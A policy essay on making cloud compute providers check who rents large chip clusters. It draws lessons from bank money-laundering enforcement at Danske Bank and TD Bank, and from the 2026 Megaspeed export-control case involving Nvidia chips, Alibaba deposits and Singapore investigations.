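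Palmcrest will object that its customer list is its most valuable asset and that Calder could use it to steal its customers. The fear is reasonable, and Microsoft would surely object too if a neocloud asked for the names of its cloud customers. An independent auditor or a government office could hold the names instead and tell Calder only whether a tenant had passed.

### Which company should answer

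The banking record is a good argument against making Calder guarantee everything Palmcrest says, because banks withdrew from whole countries under a milder duty. But if Palmcrest alone checked tenants, Meridian could choose its own inspector. It is probably best to make the operator answer for how it selects and supervises its resellers, and to require a separate check on every tenant above a compute threshold. Palmcrest would still be liable for lying. Calder would be liable if it never asked about a large tenant or ignored readings that contradicted the answer, but not if Palmcrest's forgeries would have fooled a competent investigator.

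This works only if Calder has readings to compare with Palmcrest's claims, and a reseller that runs its own software on the machines can falsify some of those readings. It also assumes that a government can reach Calder more easily than the reseller. When Microsoft rents from a small neocloud and resells the capacity, Microsoft is the bigger and better-supervised company, so it should do the checking.

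The 2024 proposal tried to allow for this by letting American resellers answer for themselves, so a Delaware shell could have qualified. A safer test would require a regulator to have inspected the reseller and approved its checks. Regulation seems to have worked on company-formation firms in some places, so it may work on resellers too. Under that test, Calder would remain responsible for Palmcrest, wherever it was incorporated, until a regulator had approved it.

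Small resellers are the most likely to lose their supply under any of these rules. A firm that leases 80 chips and rents them to universities earns Calder too little to pay for an investigator. Calder should have to identify that firm and its owners, and ask about its tenants only if its total lease exceeds the threshold. Meridian could exploit this by renting from a dozen small resellers, so Calder should add together leases that share an owner.

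## What bank enforcement shows about duties to know customers

Whichever company checks Meridian will have a conflict of interest, because Meridian pays it. Banks have had the same conflict for decades, and governments have fined them billions of dollars for letting it weaken their checks. Their record is probably the best evidence of how private firms behave when a government orders them to police their own customers.

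### Why governments rely on gatekeepers

Governments usually turn to gatekeepers when they can't easily reach the wrongdoer. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when governments should also impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the wrong, such as a fraudulent company's accountants.

A pharmacist is a good gatekeeper for strong painkillers. She can tell in seconds whether a customer has a valid prescription, and if she refuses a sale, she loses only the price of one bottle. The customer also can't easily find a laxer pharmacy, because any pharmacist who sells without a prescription risks losing their licence. The duty to check prescriptions would work much less well if they were easy to forge, if one customer bought half her stock, or if the pharmacy next door never checked.

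Gilson (1990) considered lawyers as gatekeepers against lawsuits brought for tactical reasons, and asked whether clients would let them play that role. The same question applies to a neocloud with one very large tenant, because the tenant may have considerable influence over how closely the neocloud checks it.

### Danske Bank in Estonia

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, acquired a small Estonian bank in 2007 and turned it into a branch. Over the next nine years, a separate team there served about 10,000 customers from outside Estonia, many of them registered in Russia, the United Kingdom or the British Virgin Islands. About €200 billion flowed through their accounts, according to the *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018). Danske commissioned the report from the law firm Bruun & Hjejle, which also advised the bank on other matters.

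Many of these customers would have been easy to spot. By September 2018, investigators had examined about 6,200 of them, starting with those with the most warning signs, and found nearly all suspicious. About 3,500 shared an address or other details with many other customers. Another 1,700 moved sums that didn't fit the revenue in their public accounts. The investigators could not say how much of the money came from crime, because a bank rarely has the information to prove that.

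Danske's head office received a warning within months of the purchase. The Estonian regulator criticised the branch in 2007, and Russia's central bank passed on concerns about tax evasion and money laundering worth "billions of rubles monthly". When the Danish FSA, Denmark's financial regulator, asked about this, Danske's head of legal affairs and its chief auditor both replied that there were no problems.

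On paper, the branch had three layers of control: its own managers, the compliance department and the internal auditors. In November 2012 the auditors gave its anti-money-laundering controls their highest rating and recommended no improvements. Yet the branch often didn't know who owned its customers, and it generally had no automatic screening of incoming payments. Some customers were unregulated middlemen moving money for people the branch couldn't name, much as Palmcrest rents chips to tenants Calder has never met.

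Head office could not easily see any of this. The branch ran its own computer system and kept many of its records in Estonian or Russian. In 2008 Danske abandoned a plan to move the branch onto the group's system because of the expense. When regulators asked questions, head office passed on the branch's assurances. In 2010 executives discussed the branch's large share of the suspicious-activity reports filed in Estonia, and one attributed it to Danske's high standards.

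The branch also depended on its foreign customers, who brought in 99 percent of its profits before credit losses in 2013, although the whole branch contributed only about 2 percent of the group's. Danske could have afforded to lose these customers, but the managers in Estonia, whom head office relied on for information, would have lost almost all their business.

In 2012, an executive nearly asked the right question, writing by hand on a memorandum about lending to these customers: "What is the motivation for these customers opening an account with Sampo?" (Sampo was the branch's old name.) The executive approved the memorandum.

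In 2013 a bank that handled dollar payments for Danske Bank's Estonian branch stopped because of money-laundering concerns, and another bank apparently agreed to replace it. Late that year an employee in Estonia reported the problems internally. A new audit confirmed them within months, but Danske did not investigate them properly or tell the authorities. The branch closed its last suspect accounts only in early 2016. Finantsinspektsioon, the Estonian regulator, credits the closures to its own inspections in 2014 and its order in 2015. Danske now admits that it had many customers who "should never have been customers with us".

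Danske's gross income from foreign customers at the branch was about 1.5 billion Danish kroner (€200 million), or 0.1 percent of the money that passed through. In December 2022 it pleaded guilty in the United States to defrauding American banks by misleading them about the branch's controls, and agreed to pay American and Danish authorities about $2 billion, eight or nine times what it had earned from those customers. A penalty of that size should deter a bank that thinks it has more than about a one in eight chance of paying it. But the penalty came fifteen years after the first warning, and most of the managers who ignored the warnings were probably thinking about that year's results.

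### TD Bank and the man with the cash

Employees at TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, saw money being laundered in its branches. Da Ying Sze, whom they knew as David, and his helpers moved about $474 million through those branches between January 2018 and February 2021. *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), the US Department of Justice charging document to which the bank's US parent pleaded guilty, describes a photograph from a Manhattan branch in July 2020. It shows Sze handling $372,000 in cash while the official owner of the account sits in the background. He did the same with $290,000 at another branch that day.

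When one employee asked how this was not money laundering, a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". David gave branch staff more than $57,000 in gift cards so they would keep processing his transactions.

TD had written policies, a qualified compliance officer and a system for employees to report suspicious customers. Prosecutors conceded that parts of its programme "appeared adequate on paper". But between January 2018 and April 2024 its monitoring software skipped 92 percent of transactions, worth $18.3 trillion. The bank added no new detection rules from 2014 until late 2022. In 2011 it switched off several rules for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to improve them, and left them off for eleven years. One of those rules would have produced 271 alerts on David's business accounts. A separate rule was meant to catch suspicious use of the payment app Zelle, but it flagged customers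 only if they moved an amount in five days that the bank's own limits barely let them move in thirty.

Some employees did try to stop David. Tellers filed internal reports, and one branch manager begged his superiors to act because his staff no longer felt comfortable serving these customers. The team that read the reports was understaffed, so in August 2020 it began telling branches not to send further reports about customers they had already reported. Several employees assumed this meant the bank had accepted the risk.

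The compliance officer was the only person who received regular reports that singled out David's companies, but she said she had not read them carefully because she thought other executives were getting them too. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds that her only comment was to ask for them less often.

TD expected its departments not to increase their spending from year to year, even as the bank grew, a policy it called a "flat cost paradigm". The head of its anti-money-laundering controls and the compliance officer both listed following this policy as an achievement in their annual reviews. According to FinCEN, TD knowingly spent about a tenth as much on these controls as comparable banks, though TD admitted only the facts in its guilty pleas.

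By Kraakman's test, TD should have been an excellent gatekeeper against David. It could detect him at no cost, and refusing one man with bags of cash would barely have reduced its profits. But the people who saw him had to rely on others, who had different priorities, to close his accounts. A duty on the bank was of little use until somebody inside it had the time, authority and incentive to carry it out.

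Outsiders found much of what TD missed. A supposed jewellery business moved nearly $120 million through its accounts before police alerted the bank in April 2022, and only then did TD report it to the authorities. TD discovered that five employees had been helping launderers withdraw money in Colombia only after police arrested one of them in October 2023. Even when TD decided to close a customer's account, it took nearly four months on average to do so, and customers moved another $5.16 billion during these delays.

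TD's penalties, announced in October 2024, totaled $3.1 billion (Fortune, 2024). The criminal part was $1.89 billion after a 20 percent reduction for cooperation and remediation, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). TD's American banks earned about $2.3 billion in 2023, so the total was roughly sixteen months' profit. In 2013, FinCEN had fined TD $37.5 million for failing to report suspicious transactions in a Ponzi scheme, or about six days' profit at the 2023 rate. That fine changed very little. After the later investigations began, TD nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in six months, so it could evidently have done so sooner.

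David tried many banks and found TD the most permissive. In 2019 TD's compliance staff noted that other banks had tightened their rules on withdrawals in Colombia and that the customers they shut out were moving to TD. Something similar may have happened in Estonia, where foreigners' total deposits didn't fall noticeably when Danske closed its business, although they halved over the next two years. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research by the economist Alessandro Peri and co-authors on how rules in one country can similarly push laundering into another.

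### When banks report too much

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) argues that raising fines on banks beyond a certain point makes matters worse, because a bank that fears them reports everything and the government can no longer tell which reports matter.

In the model, a bank examines a payment and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The bank can report the payment or stay silent, but a short report can't convey how suspicious it is. If the government later uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent payment. The bank will therefore report even a payment that looks clean if

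(chance it is laundering anyway) × (chance the government finds out) × (fine) > (cost of a report).

Suppose one payment in 100 is laundering and the bank's signal is right 90 percent of the time. About one in 12 of the payments that look suspicious will then be laundering, compared with one in 892 of those that look clean. If a report costs $50 and the government uncovers a tenth of unreported laundering, the bank starts reporting clean-looking payments once the fine exceeds

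$50 × 892 ÷ 0.1 = $446,000.

If the fine is above that level, the bank reports every payment. The share of reported payments that are laundering then falls from one in 12 to one in 100, the same as among all payments, so the government learns nothing from the reports. A very small fine also fails. If examining a payment costs $1, the bank won't do it unless the fine is at least about $7,100.

Takáts also concluded that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will investigate serious crimes harder, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to be caught, and a smaller fine is enough to make it report. His other remedies include a fee for each report and a period free of fines for banks that report well.

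American figures fit the model. Banks' suspicious-activity reports grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, as fines rose steeply. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, though some of the decline could be because investigators had other urgent work after the attacks of September 2001.

The number of reports filed by all types of business has since grown from fewer than 700,000 in 2004 to about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 banks in 2018 and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4 percent of their reports. That figure can miss some uses of the reports, because police can search a database of them without contacting the bank. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed six federal agencies and estimated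 that more than 72 percent of their investigators had used bank reports between 2015 and 2018.

Italian evidence suggests that governments can get banks to file more suspicious transaction reports without lowering their quality. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections with banks that inspectors had not visited. Inspections led to more reports, and the increase was not limited to poor ones. An inspector can ask a bank why it reported one customer and ignored another, whereas the fines in Takáts's model apply only when a bank fails to report.

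Danske and TD both reported too little. Danske's Estonian branch reported 653 of its roughly 10,000 foreign customers, and TD failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions, according to FinCEN. Fear of large fines seems to have led careful banks to file more reports, but not careless ones to hire more staff. More frequent inspections might reduce both over-reporting and understaffing.

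### How much dirty money the controls stop

Ronald Pol, a researcher on money-laundering policy, estimated in 2020 that governments recover about $3 billion of some $3 trillion in criminal proceeds each year, or 0.1 percent. He also estimated that compliance costs more than a hundred times the sum recovered. Official estimates of the share recovered are only slightly higher. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime suggested in 2011 that authorities worldwide intercept less than 1 percent of laundered money, probably about 0.2 percent. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that European authorities confiscated 1.1 percent of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014.

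All these figures depend on guesses about how much criminal money exists, but any plausible estimate leaves criminals with nearly all their money. The cost estimates also vary widely. The Government Accountability Office examined 11 American banks and found that in 2018 compliance took less than 1 percent of operating expenses at the three largest and about 2 percent at the three smallest. Spagnolo and Nyreröd (2021) point out in *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers* that the Financial Action Task Force has achieved broad compliance among more than 180 countries, but that its effect on laundering remains in doubt.

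The amount of money confiscated doesn't include crimes that were deterred, such as a bribe an official turns down because he couldn't safely spend it. The fees launderers charge are an indirect measure of deterrence. Takáts cites estimates that they take 5 to 15 percent of the money they clean. If banks asked no questions, criminals could pay ordinary bank charges instead, and Danske earned only about 0.1 percent. The controls therefore seem to make crime substantially less profitable, though part of the launderers' fee may pay for things unrelated to bank checks.

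A tax of this kind would do less to deter a secret training run. A drug dealer who loses 15 percent has less reason to sell drugs, but a government-backed developer would probably pay 15 percent more for its chips and carry on.

### Where computing power differs from money

| | Payments through a bank | Large training runs on rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| Customers to watch | More than 10 million at TD | Perhaps a few dozen at one provider |
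| Time to act | Money can leave the same day | Weeks or months |
| What the firm can see | Amounts, and the names at each end of its own payments | Number of chips, hours, power and network traffic |
| Other sellers | Thousands of banks | Few for the largest clusters, many for small ones |
| Importance of one customer | Usually tiny | Sometimes most of the provider's revenue |
| Past cases | Decades of prosecutions and published warning signs | Almost none |

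The low interception figures are therefore a poor guide to how well checks on large training runs would work. TD's software missed billions of payments, many of them small. A provider with 50,000 chips working as one cluster knows where they are and has weeks to ask what they are being used for. But it could still act too late. Larkspur's hypothetical run lasts 60 days, so a provider that took as long as TD to close an account would cut Larkspur off about two months after the run had finished. A rule on suspensions would need to set a deadline measured in days.

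Missing one training run could also matter more than missing one case of money laundering. Police can sometimes trace and seize laundered money years later, but they can't do the same with a model that its developer has already copied. Stopping nine runs out of ten might not be enough, even though it would be a remarkable record by banking standards.

Crying wolf is a smaller worry for the largest runs. If providers send a regulator thirty reports a year, each can run to many pages and an official can call with questions, so the model's assumption that a report contains only the label "suspicious" no longer holds. The problem could return at the remote access rule's threshold of about 760 H100s, where there are far more customers and providers may have little idea which of them are dangerous. If the bank's signal in the earlier example were right only 60 percent of the time, fines below about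 $35,000 would be too low to make the bank check, fines above about $75,000 would make it report everything, and a regulator would have to be quite lucky to set a fine between the two.

The gap between written procedures and actual practice at banks carries over almost entirely to computing providers. The 2024 customer-identification proposal relied on providers to review their own programmes, and Danske Bank's Estonian branch passed several such reviews. An inspector would learn more by comparing a provider's files on five large customers with the readings from those customers' clusters.

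The Estonian branch is also a warning about neoclouds that depend on one customer. A bank loses little by refusing one person, but a neocloud that refuses its main customer may not be able to repay the loans on its chips. Such a neocloud is the provider worst placed to judge that customer, so a regulator should probably do it instead. In a larger company, whoever can suspend a customer should have a separate budget and shouldn't report to the sales department.

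Lax checks attract customers to both banks and computing providers, so inspectors should visit small providers as well as big ones, perhaps starting with any whose large customers recently left a stricter provider.

Drawing on American experience, Spagnolo and Nyreröd propose paying whistleblowers who bring regulators valuable information about serious failures. Danske's whistleblower went to the bank's own managers, who let the business run for another two years. Heim and colleagues have also suggested whistleblower rewards for compute. An engineer who runs a large cluster may know that a customer's story is false long before any inspector visits, but needs someone outside the company to tell.

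Banks have a settled idea of what suspicious activity looks like, but compute providers can't reuse it. Estonia's financial intelligence unit gave banks examples in 2008, such as a single unusually large payment with no good explanation, and banks everywhere can study decades of convictions. Hardly anyone has been convicted over a secret training run, and training a very large model is usually legal, so a provider told to report "suspicious" training would have to guess what the government was worried about.

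Banks also file a simpler report for any cash transaction above $10,000, which requires no opinion about the customer. Early rules for compute could follow that model and have providers report only the fact that a customer has passed the threshold, that its owner remains unidentified, or that its cluster is behaving differently from what the customer declared. Officials could decide which cases to investigate and publish their findings without names, so that providers gradually learn what to look for.

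## Megaspeed and the enforcement of chip rules against cloud companies

On 23 November 2026, four days after the remote access rule took effect, BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud, to the Entity List. American officials had been investigating since 2024 whether restricted Nvidia chips had reached China through the company, and Singapore's police had been looking into its server purchases since early 2025. Neither government had charged Megaspeed by the time of the listing, and the company denies wrongdoing. Enough documents have become public, though, to ask what the firms that supplied, housed and financed it could have known.

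### A games company that became a chip buyer

Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese games business. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that in March 2023 the company took its present name and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who was Megaspeed's managing director from March to November 2023. That November, a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, became Megaspeed's sole owner. The only listed director of both companies is a Singaporean.

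A seller who searched the register for Megaspeed in 2024 would have found a Singapore parent and a Singaporean director, but not Huang. Yet when American agents visited in June 2025, they interviewed her as chief executive. Singapore's investigators also regarded her as chief executive, chairperson and one of the key controllers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025. Her absence from the register doesn't prove that the listed director was a front, because a company may lawfully have a chief executive who isn't a director.

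Megaspeed had no revenue in 2023 and assets of $33 million. In 2024 it had revenue of $294 million and assets of $3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Bloomberg calculated that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, and later called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-east Asia. A company that small can't buy billions of dollars' worth of servers with its own money, so any seller had good reason to ask whose money it was.

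Nvidia was in a good position to ask, since Megaspeed describes itself as one of its cloud partners. However, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged a personal relationship with Alice Huang, who is not a relative, according to China Money Network. This matters for customer checks because employees may not voice doubts about a customer whose boss is close to their own. Reuters could not verify reports that Alice Huang helped arrange smuggling, and Nvidia says it has no reason to believe that anyone compromised its secrets or national security.

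### Alibaba's deposits

On 18 June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Apex could claim the assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found the pledge in company records, where it was still active in November 2026. A careful supplier or landlord could probably have found it there too.

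In May 2026 Culper Research, an American short-seller, alleged that Alibaba might have sent billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper had bet against Nvidia's shares, so it stood to gain if investors believed the allegation. A pledge also doesn't show how much money changed hands.

Reuters has since reported figures that partly fit the allegation. It reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), that total includes loans, refundable deposits, amendments to earlier contracts and about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, so it is not a measure of sales. Dividing some of the larger entries by the number of machines or megawatts gives a better idea of the business.

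| Entry in the records | Amount | Amount per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Apex deposit for 615 computing modules, March 2025 | $2.12 billion | $3.4 million |
| Apex deposit for 440 Blackwell systems, March 2025 | $1.52 billion | $3.5 million |
| Order for 249 GB300 Blackwell modules, July 2025 | $804 million | $3.2 million |
| Order for 2,248 servers with H200 chips | $547 million | $243,000 |
| Agreement with Apex for 2,248 computing modules | $445 million | $198,000 |
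| Seven-year agreement for 96 megawatts in Malaysia, May 2025 | $897 million | $1.3 million per megawatt a year |

The GB300 modules cost $3.2 million each, so they are probably full racks of 72 chips. Apex's deposits come to about the same amount per machine, so Alibaba may have been advancing most of the cost of the hardware it was going to use. The number 2,248 appears in both an order for servers and an agreement with Apex. The simplest explanation is that Megaspeed bought those servers because Apex had agreed to rent them, though the match could be a coincidence.

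If Alibaba chose the machines, paid for them in advance and held a claim over them, BIS could argue that they were for Alibaba and needed a licence, even if they never left Malaysia. Megaspeed could answer that it owned the machines and was only renting them out. The records don't settle the matter. They neither identify the final users nor show hardware reaching China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Reuters could not establish which deals went through or whether anyone obtained licences.

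One agreement with Apex would have added 44,820 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second) by 28 February 2026. Even if that figure is for 4-bit numbers and includes the doubled speeds that chip makers advertise, it comes to about 90 million TPP, more than seven times the remote access rule's threshold.

### What the supplier, the landlord and the bank could see

Speedmatrix placed its largest recorded equipment orders with Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker. Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List since 2023. The listing restricts exports to Inspur but not sales to a separate company in California. Aivres would have known the buyer's name, the number of machines and the delivery address, and it had a commercial reason to ask how a two-year-old cloud business would pay. Aivres did not respond to Reuters.

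The July 2025 order is the most awkward for Nvidia because it had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. If Aivres delivered those racks, Nvidia's ban may have stopped only its direct sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia told Reuters that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

The agreement for 96 megawatts, with the Malaysian operator YTL DC South, required a $300 million bank guarantee. A bank would want to see how Megaspeed earned its money before giving one, and might well have noticed that one Chinese group was paying billions in advance. But the $3.6 billion in deposits from Alibaba, which would make an export officer suspicious, may make Megaspeed look like a good risk to a lender.

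### Two governments and one company

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 after it detected suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. On 24 June, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers.

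Singapore learned from that visit that the United States was interested in Megaspeed, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs. By then, Singapore's police had been investigating the company for four months over possible false declarations about servers that had passed through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere.

The police in Singapore needed records from abroad that might show where the servers were meant to go, especially records from Supermicro, an American server maker. The ministry says that Supermicro gave "limited cooperation" and that American officials did little to help, although Singapore asked them in July 2025 and several times from September. This is one government's account, and the joint American statement doesn't mention the requests. If the account is right, the police were waiting for records that American officials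 could have subpoenaed.

In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but that she had knowingly given the police inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. No court has tested the conclusion that she misled the police, but it is the closest thing to an official finding against anyone at Megaspeed, and it concerns who controlled the company. Investigations continue into Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

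### The denials

Megaspeed gave its fullest reply on 23 December 2025, after a Bloomberg article. It said BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it within six months, and that the inspections confirmed there was "no evidence of any violations". Nvidia has said the diversion claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked" in 2025. Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and will contest its own place on the Entity List, according to *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026).

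These denials deserve some weight. Megaspeed says three sets of inspectors visited, and neither government has published evidence that any of its chips went to China. But a visit shows only that the machines were there on that day, and the American visit was apparently in Singapore, while the servers that worried the police had gone to Malaysia. Megaspeed's claim that BIS cleared it is also hard to reconcile with the criminal investigation that the Department of Justice took over after the visit. A cautious seller may drop a customer without having caught it doing anything wrong, so Nvidia's position is less contradictory than it looks.

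In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance with export law. A count by serial number could settle many questions if outsiders can check it, and they could start with electricity use. If Megaspeed received everything in its largest Aivres orders, it has about 6,500 servers and 249 racks. At roughly 10 kilowatts per server and 130 per rack, those would draw close to 100 megawatts when busy. An investigator who added up the landlords' meter readings could tell whether most of the machines were still running at those sites.

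### Seventeen months before the listing

In the seventeen months between Nvidia's refusal to sell and the listing by BIS, Speedmatrix recorded the $804 million order for Blackwell racks and a proposed $781 million deal for another 100 megawatts of data-centre space.

BIS could add Megaspeed to the Entity List without waiting for a conviction or inviting comments first. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS justified the listing by a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any diversion had happened. Most of the facts behind such a judgement seem to have been available in the summer of 2025. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the Commerce Department's handling of the restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

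The Commerce Department's partial excuse is that it paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Prosecutors may have feared that a public listing would prompt suspects to destroy evidence. But American agents had already interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, so the company knew it was under suspicion.

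DayOne, a data-centre company in Singapore, and the Malaysian government responded quickly to the BIS listing. DayOne had leased 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix. On 24 November, the day after the listing, it began telling its lenders that it was ending the arrangement, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). DayOne had a strong reason to hurry because it hopes to sell shares in the United States. Malaysia advised its data-centre operators not to host or serve any of the seven listed companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

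DayOne already had the lease and the electricity readings, and BIS gave it an official name that it could show to its lenders. DayOne's withdrawal creates a new problem because the tenant's machines will have to move elsewhere, and chips are probably easiest to lose track of in transit.

The listing may also have gaps. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts include seven subsidiaries in five countries, and BIS named four of them. The affiliates rule would normally have extended the listing to the other three, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it. Unless Megaspeed has closed those three, they can still try to buy American chips under their own names, although a seller who recognises the connection should treat it as a warning sign.

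### Smuggling, fraud and lawful rental

The law has treated the various ways Chinese companies get Nvidia chips very differently, although people often call all of them "smuggling".

| Conduct | Example | Legal position before 19 November 2026 | What has followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping advanced chips to China without a licence | Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre | Illegal under US law | Journalists reported it in November 2026 |
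| Lying to a supplier when buying servers | Four people and four companies in Singapore | Fraud under Singapore law | Criminal charges |
| Selling to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary | Purchases in countries such as Malaysia | BIS considers it illegal without a licence | Operators may keep using the chips |
| Renting chips abroad to a Chinese company | INF Tech's rental in Indonesia | Generally lawful, though BIS now disputes some cases | Large rentals need a licence by 17 February 2027 |

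The Shanghai case is the clearest evidence that restricted Blackwell chips are physically in China. The hardware there included a GB300 rack, one of Nvidia's most powerful products, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). A company named Shuoyao had offered the rack as security for a $14 million loan, and Bloomberg traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte. Shuoyao describes its ties with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", according to Stan's *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (2026). The rack's presence at a site linked to Alice Huang doesn't prove that Megaspeed supplied it.

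The loan papers included the rack's serial number. A second company at the site described a Blackwell server in the papers for a loan from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency, according to *Технологія Nvidia Blackwell, що використовується на китайському майданчику, пов'язана з Еліс Хуан* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's report. The lenders knew what the machines were because they wanted to be able to seize them. They had no duty to tell the United States, and their filings helped journalists more than any customer declaration would have.

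Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export rules. Between February 2025 and July 2026, it charged the four people and four companies with offences including fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison. A supplier's questions about the final user are therefore useful even though a determined buyer will lie, because the lie may give a foreign prosecutor grounds for a charge.

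Sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad are harder to judge. A supply-chain source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips went to these buyers in the year or so before BIS confirmed in May 2026 that such sales needed a licence (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). Nvidia said BIS had already told it about the requirement by letter. If so, Nvidia had no loophole to use, but a server maker that received no letter might honestly have thought it could sell without a licence.

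### The 1.5-gigawatt estimate

Court cases show only the smuggling that was caught. SemiAnalysis has tried to estimate the total, and Nanos and colleagues write there that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is about four-fifths of the power OpenAI's fleet drew at the end of 2025.

SemiAnalysis bases the estimate on its own supply-chain data, which show more chips leaving factories than it can find in data centres outside China. But some of the missing chips may be in warehouses, waiting for power, or in unannounced data centres.

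Nanos and colleagues also support the figure with public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending to China. The numbers differ because Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia and China counts it as an import from Taiwan. The difference is therefore a rough measure of servers that reach China through other countries.

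That trade is often legal, because the same customs category covers ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues use price to tell AI servers from ordinary ones. Servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and the average rose sharply in 2026. These prices seem to be good evidence of AI hardware, since Megaspeed paid about $243,000 for a server with H200 chips and an ordinary server costs far less.

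But a high price doesn't show that a shipment was illegal. Since January 2026 BIS has been willing to license chips up to about the level of the H200 for China, and a licensed server that came through Malaysia would look the same in these statistics. The prices suggest that many of the machines were above that level, although a few $3 million racks among many cheap servers could produce the same average.

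The public figures also account for only part of the estimate. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of these imports in 2026. At $400,000 each, that is 27,500 servers, and at 10 to 14 kilowatts a server they would draw

27,500 × 10 to 14 kilowatts ≈ 275 to 385 megawatts,

or about a fifth to a quarter of 1.5 gigawatts. The remainder would have to come from earlier years and from routes that the company can see only in its private data. Nanos and colleagues think the largest source is re-export from the United States itself.

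The trade figures are strong evidence that a large number of AI servers went to China, probably including many that lacked a required licence, but they are weak evidence for the specific figure of 1.5 gigawatts. They also leave out chips that stay in Malaysia and serve Chinese customers remotely, so they don't cover most of what Megaspeed was openly selling.

### How much BIS can enforce

Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to the joint statement. The Commerce Department has also raised the monetary penalties in its export cases eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. Those penalties cover all kinds of exports, not just chips, and a few large settlements could account for most of the increase.

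The statement omits the number of BIS investigators and the number of inspections they make abroad, which would be a better guide to a smuggler's chance of getting caught. Megaspeed's case suggests that BIS is good at spotting suspicious buyers but slow to act. Its monitoring worked in 2024, when the company's purchases were rising quickly, but its agents didn't visit until June 2025.

More inspectors would help, but BIS has no right to enter a foreign building without permission. Singapore describes the June 2025 visit as voluntary. BIS can insist on access only by threatening to cut off future supplies, which matters little to a company that already has its chips. Otherwise it depends on local police, who investigate breaches of their own country's law.

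### Duties, information and enforcement

What went wrong depends on what Megaspeed did. If the chips stayed in South-east Asia and Alibaba used them over the internet, the main failure was that American rules let a neocloud rent to Chinese companies on an enormous scale without having to tell anyone. More investigators would not have helped, because the most BIS could have argued was that the machines were really Alibaba's.

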